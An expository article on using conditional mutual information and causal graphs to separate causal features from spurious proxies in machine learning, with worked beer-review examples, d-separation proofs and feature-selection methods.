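# Conditional mutual information as a test for causal and spurious features

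## Background: proxies, causal graphs and conditional mutual information

Conditional mutual information (CMI), a quantity from information theory, measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about a second when a third is already known. Machine learning researchers use it to separate features that cause the label, the variable a model predicts, from proxies, or spurious features, which correlate with the label without causing it. A feature here is a measured variable, a part of the input such as a sentence or an image patch, or a number that a trained network computes from the input.

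### Models that rely on proxies

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a classifier of this kind to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers then showed ten predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 suspected that it used the snow. After the students also saw which parts of each image drove the prediction, 3 still trusted the model and 25 suspected that it used the snow.

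A classifier can be accurate on held-out data and still rely on spurious features. In the same paper, a text classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity got 94.0% right on held-out posts, but only 57.3% on web pages gathered separately. The posts contained author names and header lines that identified the newsgroup. When the researchers trained a version without many of these features, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-out posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the version that did worse on the web pages.

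A recurring example in work on CMI comes from beer reviews. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, consider reviews that comment on a beer's appearance, smell and taste. Annotators read the comments on smell and label the smell good or bad. Models that pick out the most predictive passage for this label often pick the comments on taste instead. A reputable brand tends to make beer that both smells and tastes good, so praise for the taste is correlated with a good smell label. In the binary version of this example in the next section, the probability of a good smell label rises from 0.5 to 0.756 given praise for the taste.

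Ordinary training does not discourage this. It minimises the average prediction error, which is the same whether a correct answer came from a cause or from a proxy. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that a model will therefore favour a strongly correlated proxy if the proxy is easier to learn. They cite pneumonia-detection networks that neglected the signs of disease and relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays, which differed between hospitals. They call such features spurious because their correlation with the label tends to change from one dataset to another. Unstable features are usually non-causal and vice versa, but a non-causal feature can be stable. Even if good taste accompanied good smell in every brewery, comments on taste would not have caused the labels, because the annotators read only the comments on smell.

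### Entropy, mutual information and CMI

The entropy of a label Y measures how uncertain its value is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible values y. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit; one that is 1 nine times in ten has 0.469 bits; a constant has none. The conditional entropy H(Y | A) is the average entropy of Y that remains after learning the value of a feature A.

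Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning A:

I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A) = Σ p(y, a) log₂ [ p(y, a) / (p(y) p(a)) ].

The second expression compares the joint distribution of Y and A with the distribution they would have if they were independent. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Y and A are independent. Unlike the ordinary correlation coefficient, it detects relationships of any shape. For example, let A be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be 1 if A is 0, and 0 otherwise. Their correlation is zero, but A determines Y completely, so I(Y; A) is 0.918 bits, which is all of Y's entropy.

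This generality does not help to separate causes from proxies. Both measures depend only on the joint distribution p(y, a), and different mechanisms can produce the same distribution. Suppose a binary feature agrees with the label nine times in ten. The feature may produce the label, the label may produce the feature, or something else may produce both. The table of four probabilities can be identical in all three cases, and any measure computed from it would then be identical too. A training method that looks for the features with the highest mutual information therefore finds associations, which may not be causal. Liu and colleagues criticize the standard way of selecting explanatory passages for this reason.

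CMI brings in a further variable, B:

I(Y; A | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | A, B) = Σ p(b) I(Y; A | B = b).

The last form is the mutual information between Y and A within each group of data that shares a value of B, averaged across groups with each weighted by its size. Since no term can be negative, the average is zero only if every term is. So I(Y; A | B) = 0 exactly when Y and A are independent given B, meaning that p(y | a, b) = p(y | b) for every combination that occurs. *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026) contrasts conditional mutual information with partial correlation, an older measure of association given other variables, which it describes as detecting only linear or monotonic relationships.

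Conditioning can lower mutual information or raise it. A temperature in Fahrenheit may be useful on its own, but it adds nothing once the temperature in Celsius is known. The opposite happens with two fair coins A and B and a label Y that is 1 when they land differently. Knowing A alone leaves Y at even odds, so I(Y; A) = 0. Once B is known, A determines Y, so I(Y; A | B) = 1 bit.

The chain rule connects the two quantities:

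I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; B) + I(Y; A | B).

To prove it, write the right-hand side as [H(Y) − H(Y | B)] + [H(Y | B) − H(Y | A, B)]. The middle terms cancel and leave H(Y) − H(Y | A, B), which is the left-hand side. Taking the features in the other order gives I(Y; A) + I(Y; B | A). The total is the same, but the share credited to each feature may differ. In the coin example, whichever feature comes second gets the entire bit. A feature's CMI is therefore defined only relative to a particular set of other features, and the difficulty of using CMI as a test for causes lies in choosing that set.

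### Causal graphs

Choosing the set requires a model of how the variables affect one another. A causal graph is such a model. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. A variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

An arrow in a causal graph represents a claim about what happens when we intervene on a variable. *Graphical Causal Models* (Shalizi, 2015) distinguishes selecting cases where a variable happens to have some value from setting the variable to that value and leaving the other mechanisms alone. In the beer example, reviews that praise the taste have good smell labels more often, but rewriting the taste comments in a review would not change its label, because the annotators do not use them. The graph therefore has an arrow from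 the smell comments to the label and none from the taste comments. It also has arrows from the brand to both sets of comments.

Three variables in a row can be connected in three ways.

| Pattern | Everyday example | The two ends, middle unknown | The two ends, middle known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: A → B → C | A power cut stops an alarm clock, and the silent alarm makes its owner late | Dependent | Independent |
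| Fork: A ← B → C | Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and sunburn | Dependent | Independent |
| Collider: A → B ← C | Rain and a randomly timed sprinkler both wet the grass | Independent | Dependent |

Colliders surprise people because conditioning on one can create a dependence between two variables that have no influence on each other. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* explains this with a thought experiment from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory. The sprinkler runs regardless of the weather, so whether it is on is no evidence about rain. But if the grass is wet and the sprinkler is off, it has probably rained. If rain and sprinkler each have probability one half, and either is enough to wet the grass, their mutual information is zero, but it rises to 0.19 bits when conditioned on the state of the grass.

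The chain and the fork, on the other hand, cannot be told apart this way. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) point out in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* that no set of independence tests can distinguish A → B → C from A ← B → C or from A ← B ← C. This limits the filter described in *Can Causality Cure Confusion Caused By Correlation (in Software Analytics)?* (2026), which discards any feature whose dependence on the label vanishes given some other feature. The filter removes proxies created by a fork, but it also removes genuine causes that act through an intermediate variable. The paper acknowledges that the filter cannot establish the direction of causation, because CMI is symmetric, and that it relies on a guess that associations of this sort are more likely to be spurious.

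### The d-separation rule

In a larger graph, two variables may be connected by many paths, each a sequence of chains, forks and colliders. Here a path is any sequence of adjacent arrows that visits no variable twice, whichever way the arrows point. The d-separation rule (the "d" stands for "directional") determines which variables must be independent given which others. A set of variables S blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

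- the path contains a variable that is in S and is not a collider on that path, so it is the middle of a chain or a fork;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in S.

One such point blocks the whole path. S d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. It d-separates two groups of variables if it d-separates each member of one group from each member of the other.

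Shalizi has an example in which all the parts of the rule matter. Smoking stains the teeth and also puts tar in the lungs; tar and asbestos both cause cancer. The only path between tooth colour and asbestos exposure is

yellow teeth ← smoking → tar → cancer ← asbestos.

When S is empty, the collider at cancer blocks the path, and tooth colour carries no information about asbestos. Adding cancer to S opens the path. A regression of tooth colour on asbestos exposure that controls for cancer will therefore, with enough data, give a significant coefficient, although asbestos has no effect on teeth. Conditioning on a record of chemotherapy would also open the path, since the record is a descendant of cancer. Adding smoking to S closes the path again, because smoking is the middle of a fork. The common advice to control for as many variables as possible is therefore unsafe, and computing CMI given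 every other feature in a dataset carries the same risk.

### From the graph to the data and back

Because d-separation is a property of a graph and CMI is a property of a probability distribution, inferring one from the other requires assumptions. Each assumption permits a different inference.

Under the causal Markov condition, every variable is independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes. It follows that if S d-separates A from Y in the causal graph, then I(Y; A | S) = 0 in the data distribution. The condition excludes descendants because a label's effects can remain informative about it even when all its causes are known. For the same reason, the Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that makes the label independent of all the others, can include features that are not causes.

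Faithfulness is the assumption that the data show no independences beyond those the graph implies. It permits the step from data to graph: if I(Y; A | S) = 0, then S d-separates A from Y, and so A cannot be a direct cause. The Markov condition alone does not support this, since the influences along two paths may cancel. Adapting an example from Averin and colleagues, let a feature A affect an intermediate variable M and also act on the label directly:

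M = 2A + e₁ and Y = 3M − 6A + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 3e₁ + e₂. A has vanished, and I(Y; A) = 0 even though A is a direct cause of Y. Shalizi calls such coincidences "conspiracies among the parameters", and with coefficients drawn at random an exact cancellation would indeed be a freak. The two coins are a less exotic violation. Each is a direct cause of the label, and each has zero mutual information with it.

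*Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses both steps in one proof. It considers a feature whose only possible open path to the label runs through an effect they share. Until that effect or one of its descendants is observed, the feature and label are d-separated, so the Markov condition alone makes the CMI zero. Observing the effect opens the path, but the proof also has to assume faithfulness to show that the CMI is then positive.

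The remaining assumption is that there are no hidden common causes, meaning that anything that influences two or more of the measured variables is also measured. Under this assumption, if A and Y remain dependent whichever S we condition on, there must be an arrow between them, in one direction or the other. Without the assumption, an unmeasured variable could explain the dependence.

Strictly, the beer example violates this assumption, because the data do not record the brand. This is harmless because the brand affects the label only through the comments on smell. But if the annotators could see the name on the bottle and gave famous beers higher scores, the taste comments would also be connected to the label through the brand, by a path that bypasses the smell comments. The taste comments would then keep a positive CMI given the smell comments, and would look like a cause without being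 one. The test can therefore mislead when something hidden directly influences both the label and a feature.

All of these statements concern the true distribution. Averin and colleagues also assume that tests on a finite sample give the correct result, and they consider this arguably the most fragile assumption in practice.

### Learned representations

Unlike the features discussed so far, those inside a neural network don't come with names. A network transforms its input x in stages. The list of numbers at a chosen stage, z = f(x), is a learned representation of the input, and each number in the list is a coordinate. Ribeiro and colleagues built the wolf classifier on such a representation. They passed each photograph through Inception, an image network that Google had already trained, and fitted a simple classifier to the numbers from an early layer. None of those coordinates was labelled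 "snow", and the researchers knew about the snow only because they had chosen the photographs.

Training gives no reason to expect each coordinate to carry a single feature. The objective rewards coordinates that are jointly useful for prediction, and many sets of coordinates are equally useful. For example, if z₁ carries the cause and z₂ the proxy, they can be replaced with z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The predictions can stay the same because the next layer can undo the change, and the total information about the label is also unchanged. But each coordinate now contains some of both features, so it no longer makes sense to ask which one is the proxy.

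A network computes its coordinates from the input, so the arrows in the causal graph run from the input to the coordinates. Overwriting a coordinate changes the model's prediction but does not change the label the annotator wrote, so strictly no coordinate is a direct cause of the label. Calling a coordinate "causal" is shorthand for saying that it carries the part of the input that causes the label. This shorthand is safe only to the extent that the coordinate reproduces that part accurately.

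Some methods try to separate proxies from the features intrinsic to the task. Ye and colleagues survey designs that split a network into branches, for instance with one encoder for each kind of feature, and designs that confine the proxies to a small part of the representation. These designs reserve a place for the proxies, but one still has to check whether training has put them there.

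## Why a proxy adds nothing once the causes are known

Liu and colleagues propose conditioning on the label's direct causes. Once these are known, a proxy has zero CMI with the label, under the assumptions stated at each step of the argument below. If a direct cause is missing from the conditioning set, the remaining features normally still carry information about the label.

### The beer example in numbers

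Liu and colleagues reduce the beer example to four variables, each of which is 1 (good) or 0 (bad). The brand, U, is a fair coin. The comments on smell, C, and the comments on taste, T, each match the brand with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent. The label, Y, matches the comments on smell with probability 0.9 and depends on nothing else. The graph is

T ← U → C → Y.

In 1,000 reviews with exactly these proportions, the labels come out as follows.

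| Comments on smell (C) | Comments on taste (T) | Reviews | Good smell labels | Share of good labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 410 | 369 | 90% |
| Good | Bad | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Bad | Good | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Bad | Bad | 410 | 41 | 10% |

C and T agree if both match the brand or both fail to, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Similarly, Y agrees with T if Y matches C and C matches T, or if both matches fail:

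P(Y = T) = 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756.

The table gives the same answer. Of the 500 reviews that praise the taste, 378 have a good smell label.

Every variable here is 1 half the time, and errors are equally likely in both directions. The mutual information between two variables that agree with probability p is then 1 − h(p), where h(p) is the entropy of a binary variable with probabilities p and 1 − p. So

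I(Y; C) = 1 − h(0.9) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits,

I(Y; T) = 1 − h(0.756) = 1 − 0.802 = 0.198 bits.

On its own, the proxy carries more than a third as much information about the label as the cause does. But it adds nothing to the cause. When the comments on smell are good, 90% of the labels are good whether or not the reviewer liked the taste, and when they are bad, 10% are. Therefore H(Y | C, T) = H(Y | C) = 0.469, and

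I(Y; T | C) = 0.469 − 0.469 = 0 bits.

The cause does add something to the proxy. Among reviews that praise the taste, 90% of the labels are good if the comments on smell are good too, and only 10% if they are bad. In bits,

I(Y; C | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | C, T) = 0.802 − 0.469 = 0.333 bits.

The correlation between C and T in the example is 0.64, and real reviews contain proxies of roughly this strength. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei and colleagues (2016) found an average correlation of 0.635 between ratings of different aspects in 1.58 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, though this figure concerns ratings rather than comments. They thought such correlations could confuse a model, so for each aspect they trained on a less correlated subset of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews.

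The arrow from C to Y is more of an idealisation. *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (2012) describes each BeerAdvocate review as free text and five ratings by the same person. The drinker's impression of the smell presumably causes both the comments and the rating. The comments are therefore a noisy record of the cause, which can leave the proxy with a positive CMI.

### Keeping every cause blocks every path

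In the general argument, the features consist of a kept part K and a left-out part L. Liu and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, if the label Y causes none of the features, K d-separates L from Y exactly when K contains all of Y's direct causes among the features. They prove each direction as a separate lemma.

Lemma 1 states that if K d-separates L from Y, then K contains all the direct causes. Suppose K leaves out a direct cause, and that cause is in L. Then a single arrow from the cause to Y forms a path from L to Y. A set can block a path only at a variable between its two ends, and this path has none, so it stays open unless we move the cause itself into K. This step uses only the d-separation rule, and it holds even if the label causes some of the features.

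Conversely, if K contains all the direct causes, it d-separates L from Y (Lemma 2). The last arrow on any path from a left-out feature to Y must point into Y, because the label causes no feature. The variable just before Y is therefore a direct cause, so it is in K. It cannot be a collider on this path, because one of its arrows points towards Y, so it blocks the path. In the beer graph, C blocks the only path from T in this way. A path stays blocked even if K also contains a collider elsewhere on it, since one blocked point is enough.

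Liu and colleagues say the assumption that the label causes no feature suits most datasets, because people usually collect the inputs first and then annotate them without editing them. They mention ColorMNIST, a set of coloured images of digits, as an exception, because someone labels each image and then edits it to fit the label. If the label does cause some features, keeping only the label's causes is no longer enough.

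The proof of Lemma 2 also assumes that the last variable before Y is one of the features. This assumption fails in Shalizi's smoking example if tooth colour is the label and cancer and asbestos exposure are the only features. Neither feature is a direct cause or an effect of tooth colour, so by the theorem any choice of K should work. But keeping cancer opens the path between asbestos and tooth colour, because smoking, the direct cause of tooth colour, is not among the features and so can't block it.

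A missing direct cause is harmless if it is independent of the features, like the annotators' random errors in the beer example. The brand does harm if it influences the annotators directly, as the previous section explained. Suppose that in one review out of five the annotator bases the label on the brand rather than the comments on smell, still with a 10% error rate. Among reviews with good comments on smell, the share of good labels is then 89.8% if the comments on taste are good and 82% if they are bad, so I(Y; T | C) rises from zero to 0.006 bits.

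### From blocked paths to zero bits

Theorem 1 is about graphs, so applying it to CMI requires the assumptions from the previous section. If K contains all the direct causes, the causal Markov condition implies that I(Y; L | K) = 0. The theorem behind this step, which *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013) reviews, covers every distribution that satisfies the condition for the graph, so the conclusion does not depend on the particular probabilities. In the beer example, I(Y; T | C) would still be zero if the 0.9s were any other values.

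The opposite inference, from I(Y; L | K) = 0 to the conclusion that K contains every direct cause, needs an assumption beyond Theorem 1. The theorem has only a weak converse: if K does not d-separate L from Y, then L and Y are dependent given K in some distribution with this graph, but that might not be the distribution behind a given dataset. Faithfulness rules out independence without d-separation. Liu and colleagues rely on faithfulness, or something like it, as well as on Theorem 1 when they remark that if we achieve independence between Y and L given K, we will have included all the direct causes.

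A weaker condition is sufficient. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) defines an arrow from C to Y to mean that intervening on C changes the distribution of Y even if we hold all other variables constant. Suppose that every combination of feature values occurs, and that the features include every direct cause of Y except random errors. Then some two groups of cases match on every feature except C but have different proportions of good labels. If C is in the left-out part L, both groups have the same kept part K, so I(Y; L | K) must be positive.

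The test therefore still works for the two violations of faithfulness in the previous section, the cancelling paths and the two coins, if we test the whole left-out part at once. In the coin example, I(Y; A, B) = 1 bit when both coins are left out, and I(Y; A | B) = 1 bit when only A is left out. The test fails when a cause has an exact copy. If K contains the copy, the original adds no information about Y, and the two groups in the argument do not exist.

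Meek (2013) proved in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* that if we draw the probabilities in a discrete graph from any smooth distribution, the chance of an unfaithful result is zero. He suggests that the interesting problems in learning from finite data come from near violations of faithfulness.

In the beer example, suppose that C and T each match the brand with probability 0.995 instead of 0.9, so that they agree in 99% of reviews. The annotators use the comments on smell as before, and I(Y; C) is still 0.531 bits. But I(Y; C | T) falls from 0.333 to 0.025 bits, because T is now almost a copy of C.

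For this reason, Janzing and colleagues reject CMI as a general measure of causal strength. To measure the strength of a cause, they cut the arrow from it to the effect, give the effect random values of the cause drawn independently of everything else, and compute the divergence between the original joint distribution and the new one. If the label has only one cause, this strength equals I(Y; C), which is 0.531 bits in both versions of the example. If the label has several causes, they prove that the CMI of one cause given the others is never greater than its strength. The CMI can be close to zero for a strong cause that nearly duplicates another, so a small positive CMI is not evidence of a weak cause.

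### Larger sets also pass

Theorem 1 guarantees that K contains all the causes, but K may also contain other features. In the beer example, keeping C alone gives a CMI of zero, and so does keeping both C and T, since nothing is then left out. In general, any set that contains all the direct causes gives a CMI of zero, even the entire input.

The direct causes are, however, the smallest set that passes, because they pass on their own and, by Lemma 1, every other set that passes contains them. A method that uses the criterion to find causes therefore also needs a preference for small sets. During training, Liu and colleagues penalize the difference between the proportion of words selected and a target proportion chosen in advance. This penalty excludes the comments on taste. It also applies to selections that are too short, so if the target is larger than the share of the text that causes the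 label, the penalty favors selecting other words as well.

### Why only the zero identifies a proxy

Since the cause has the higher CMI in the beer example, it might seem that we could find causes by ranking features by CMI. For two features A and B, this gives the same order as plain mutual information. The chain rule allows us to add the features in either order:

I(Y; A) + I(Y; B | A) = I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; B) + I(Y; A | B).

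Rearranging gives

I(Y; A | B) − I(Y; B | A) = I(Y; A) − I(Y; B).

This equation requires no causal assumption. In the beer example, both sides equal 0.333 bits, with 0.333 − 0 on the left and 0.531 − 0.198 on the right.

The order stays the same because conditioning on the other feature subtracts the same amount from both. Here that amount is 0.198 bits, which is all of T's information about Y. In *Quantifying unique information*, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) call this amount the co-information and interpret it as the information about Y that A and B share, minus the information available only from the two together. Comparing only the information unique to each feature would also leave the order unchanged, because for any measure of unique information that fits their decomposition, the difference between the two features is again I(Y; A) − I(Y; B).

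If C is the only cause of the label Y, mutual information correctly ranks it at least as high as the proxy T. I(Y; T | C) is then zero, so I(Y; C) − I(Y; T) = I(Y; C | T), which cannot be negative. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, reach a similar conclusion from the causal graph, since any association between the proxy and the label must pass through the cause. They attribute the weakness of maximising mutual information to the search, because a model that starts by selecting irrelevant words can improve by moving towards either the cause or the proxy, and may get stuck at the proxy.

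With several causes, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the label follows the comments on appearance, D, in four reviews out of five, and the comments on smell, C, in the rest. C and D are independent fair coins, and the comments on taste, T, match D with probability 0.9. C and D are then direct causes of the label, and T is a proxy for D.

| Information about the label, in bits | Smell, C (cause) | Taste, T (proxy) |
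|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.029 | 0.320 |
| Given the other feature in this table | 0.051 | 0.342 |
| Given the other feature and D | 0.108 | 0 |

The proxy's mutual information is 0.291 bits higher than the cause's. Conditioning each on the other raises both values but leaves the gap unchanged, as the identity requires. The proxy's CMI falls to zero only when D is added to the conditioning set, while the cause's CMI stays positive. Someone who had not measured D would see two positive CMIs, and the proxy's would be larger.

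## Selecting features one at a time, and what the selected set contains

Theorem 1 provides a way to check a set of features, but not to find one. Thirty features form more than a billion possible sets, so checking them all is impractical. Classical selection procedures build the set one feature at a time. They suit named features, such as the columns of a table. Their designers mostly wanted to make good predictions rather than find causes, and this affects which features the procedures select.

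### Growing and shrinking

The procedure starts with an empty set and makes two passes. In the growing pass, we compute the CMI between the label and each remaining feature given the features already chosen, add the feature with the largest value, and repeat until every remaining value is zero. In the shrinking pass, we compute the CMI between the label and each chosen feature given the other chosen features. If any value is zero, we remove that feature and recompute the values.

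In the beer example, the growing pass compares I(Y; C) = 0.531 bits with I(Y; T) = 0.198 bits and adds C, the comments on smell. The comments on taste, T, then have a CMI of zero, so the pass ends. The shrinking pass keeps C because I(Y; C) is positive. The selected set therefore contains only the direct cause. The procedure does not need the length penalty that Liu and colleagues used, because it never adds a feature that contributes no further information.

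The shrinking pass matters when a proxy is the best single predictor. Suppose the annotators give a good label when the comments praise both the smell (C) and the appearance (D), but 10% of their labels are wrong. C and D are independent, and each is true half the time. Each review ends with a verdict, V, which follows the same rule with its own 10% error rate. The annotators do not read the verdict, so it is not a cause. But it carries 0.230 bits about the label on its own, compared with 0.147 for each cause. The growing pass therefore adds V first, then one of the causes (0.077 bits given V), then the other (0.106 bits given both). Once both causes are in the set, the verdict adds no information, I(Y; V | C, D) = 0, so the shrinking pass removes it.

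The growing pass can also stop too early. In the two-coin example, neither coin is informative on its own, so the pass ends before adding anything. A search that considers one feature at a time has to assume faithfulness, unlike a test of all the left-out features together.

### How prediction leads to the same scores

By 2011 researchers had proposed at least 17 scores for choosing features, most of them designed by hand. Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, derived a score from a standard objective instead, the probability that a model assigns to the training labels given the selected features. Let K be the kept part, L the left-out part and q the model's predicted distribution. They take the average logarithm of q(y | k), multiply and divide inside it by the true probability p(y | k), and then do the same with p(y | k, l). With unlimited data,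 the average negative log-likelihood becomes

E[log p(y | k) / q(y | k)] + I(Y; L | K) + H(Y | K, L).

The first term measures how far the model falls short of the best possible predictions from K. The last term is the uncertainty that remains when all the features are known, and no selection can change it. This family of methods chooses the features before fitting the model, so the task is to minimise I(Y; L | K). Theorem 1 sets the same quantity to zero, but the derivation here doesn't involve causes.

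In the beer example, a perfect model that keeps C has an average loss of 0.469 bits, all of it from the last term. The loss of a perfect model that keeps only T is higher by I(Y; C | T) = 0.333 bits. By the chain rule, adding a feature lowers the middle term by that feature's CMI given the current set. The growing pass therefore minimises this term greedily, adding the feature that lowers it most at each step, and the shrinking pass removes whichever features raise it least when removed.

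An exact score requires the joint distribution of the label, the candidate and every feature already chosen. With ten binary features in the set, that distribution has 4,096 entries. Most practical scores therefore use only low-order terms, which involve two or three variables at a time. Brown and colleagues relate them to the exact score of a candidate A, given the chosen set S, through the identity

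I(Y; A | S) = I(Y; A) − I(A; S) + I(A; S | Y).

They call the three terms relevancy, redundancy and conditional redundancy. For the comments on taste, with C already chosen, the score is 0.198 − 0.320 + 0.122 = 0. Two well-known scores, MIFS and mRMR, replace the redundancy with a sum or an average over pairs of features and drop the conditional redundancy, so they miss features that are informative only in combination. For the second coin, the exact score is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 bit, but it is zero without the conditional redundancy.

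Brown and colleagues observed the consequences on MADELON, an artificial dataset of 500 features designed so that features have to be judged jointly. Probes, which are irrelevant features added as distractors, made up 82% of the features mRMR selected and 92% of those MIFS selected. Scores that kept the last term in pairwise form selected no probes.

Their recommended score, JMI, does keep it. JMI ranks candidates by the average of I(Y; A | B) over the chosen features B, which works well for prediction but is not a substitute for the causal test. If C and D are already in the set for the reviews with a closing verdict, I(Y; V | C) and I(Y; V | D) are both 0.160 bits, so the verdict gets a JMI score of 0.160, although its CMI given both causes is zero. Estimates of the exact score get worse as the set grows. On GISETTE, a handwriting dataset with 5,000 features and 6,000 training examples,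 selection with the exact score stopped after 13 features because all the others looked equally irrelevant.

### The Markov boundary

The IAMB algorithm, which Tsamardinos and Aliferis published in 2003, uses the same two passes. Brown and colleagues note that it finds the label's Markov boundary if the data are faithful to a causal graph. This boundary contains the label's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

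The d-separation rule explains why, because the set blocks every path from the label to a feature outside it. If a path leaves the label through a direct cause, that cause blocks it, as in Lemma 2. If it leaves through a direct effect and the next arrow points out of the effect, the effect is the middle of a chain and blocks the path. If the next arrow points into the effect, the effect is a collider, and keeping it opens the path. The effect's other cause, at the far end of that arrow, must then be in the set too, where it blocks the path. The set needs all of these features, because nothing can block a single arrow, as in Lemma 1, and only the effect's other cause can close the path that the effect opened.

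Theorem 1 assumes that the label causes none of the features, in which case the boundary consists of the label's direct causes. If the label does cause some features, the procedure also selects features that are not causes of the label.

Suppose the website puts a badge, E, on beers with a good smell label, and gets it wrong 10% of the time. The badge agrees with the comments on smell with probability 0.82, so

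I(Y; E | C) = H(E | C) − H(E | Y) = 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits.

The cause C and the badge E each have 0.531 bits of mutual information with the label, and 0.211 bits given the other, so no threshold on these values can keep one and reject the other. Removing a badge would not change any label, but we need outside knowledge to tell that, for instance that the website awarded the badge after the annotators had finished.

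The other causes of an effect are stranger, because they may have nothing to do with the label. Suppose a database stores each label as a score, W, but some entries use a reversed scale. R is 1 for the reversed entries, and

W = Y XOR R,

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. Whether an entry is reversed is independent of the beer, so I(Y; R) = 0. But someone who knows the stored score needs R to recover the label. If half the entries are reversed at random, I(Y; R | W) = 1 bit, the largest value possible for a binary label.

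This exact version violates faithfulness, and the two passes work poorly on it. With half the entries reversed, the stored score is also independent of the label, so the growing pass adds neither W nor R. With one in five reversed, the growing pass adds C, then W (0.105 bits), then R (0.364 bits). But W and R together determine the label, so C has a CMI of zero given both, and the shrinking pass removes C, even though it is the only direct cause in the data.

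Small errors in the database restore faithfulness. If 20% of entries are reversed and the stored score is also wrong 10% of the time, the procedure runs as follows (all values in bits).

| Feature | Alone | Given C | Given C and W | Given the other chosen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on smell, C | 0.531 | Chosen | Chosen | 0.211 |
| Stored score, W | 0.173 | 0.064 | Chosen | 0.211 |
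| Reversed scale, R | 0 | 0 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| Comments on taste, T | 0.198 | 0 | 0 | Not chosen |

The selected set is the Markov boundary, which contains a cause, an effect, and the effect's other cause. It excludes the proxy T, as we would hope from Theorem 1, but two of its three features do not cause the label.

An unmeasured common cause of a feature and the label has a similar effect. If annotators go by the brand in half the reviews, instead of one in five as in the previous section, the CMI of the comments on taste rises from 0.006 to 0.029 bits. The growing pass would add the comments on taste in either case, and adding more measured features would not help, because only conditioning on the brand blocks the path.

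### Fully and partially informative features

If the input includes effects of the label, or shares a hidden common cause with it, the direct causes no longer contain all the information the input has about the label. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) draw a distinction on this basis in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They consider data from several environments, which are sources such as hospitals or cameras whose correlations may differ. A feature is invariant if it is informative about the label and the average label for each of its values is the same in every environment. Invariant features are often, but not always, the causes of the label.

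The invariant features Φ(X) are fully informative if, in every environment, the label Y is independent of the whole input X given Φ(X), i.e. I(Y; X | Φ(X)) = 0. They are partially informative if this independence fails in at least one environment. The comments on smell are fully informative in the basic beer example, but only partially informative when the data include the badge.

Coloured MNIST, the set of digits from the previous section whose colours correlate with their labels, has two versions. In one, the digit's shape fully determines the label. In the original version, the labels contain random errors and the colours follow the erroneous labels, so colour carries information that the shape does not. Ahuja and colleagues report that invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for features whose best predictor is the same in every environment, improved on ordinary training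 by 50% in the original version but did no better in the other.

They think that most datasets with human labels have fully informative invariant features, because people label a digit by its shape and ignore its colour. Blurred images would be an exception, because annotators may use the background to guess what the object is. The background would then cause the label in the sense used here, since changing it would change what the annotators write.

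Even with fully informative features, a CMI of zero does not stop a trained model from using a proxy. In one of Ahuja and colleagues' examples, the label equals a binary cause x₁, and a binary proxy x₂ agrees with x₁ more often than not. A linear classifier predicts 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > (w₁ + w₂)/2.

Every choice of weights with w₁ > |w₂| classifies all the training data correctly, including w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.9. But if the proxy is −1 in a new environment, that classifier misclassifies every case with x₁ = 1. Selecting features in advance avoids this because a model can't put weight on a feature it isn't given.

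### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

A positive CMI can arise in two ways. A feature may carry information that the other features lack, or it may make the other features more informative. Partial information decomposition separates the two by dividing the total I(Y; A, B) into four non-negative parts: information unique to A, information unique to B, redundant information that both carry, and synergistic information that is available only from the two together. The information in A alone is its unique part plus the redundant part. Subtracting this from the total gives

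I(Y; B | A) = (information unique to B) + (synergistic information).

*Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the target consists of three independent fair bits, Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃. A contains Z₁, Z₂ and an encrypted copy of Z₃, and B contains Z₂ and the key, which is another random bit. Z₁ is then unique to A, Z₂ is redundant, and Z₃ is synergistic because recovering it requires both the encrypted copy and the key. Given A, B has a CMI of 1 bit with the target, all of it synergistic. The key has the same role as the record of reversed entries in the beer database. A feature that is independent of the target has no unique or redundant information about it, so any CMI it has must come from synergy.

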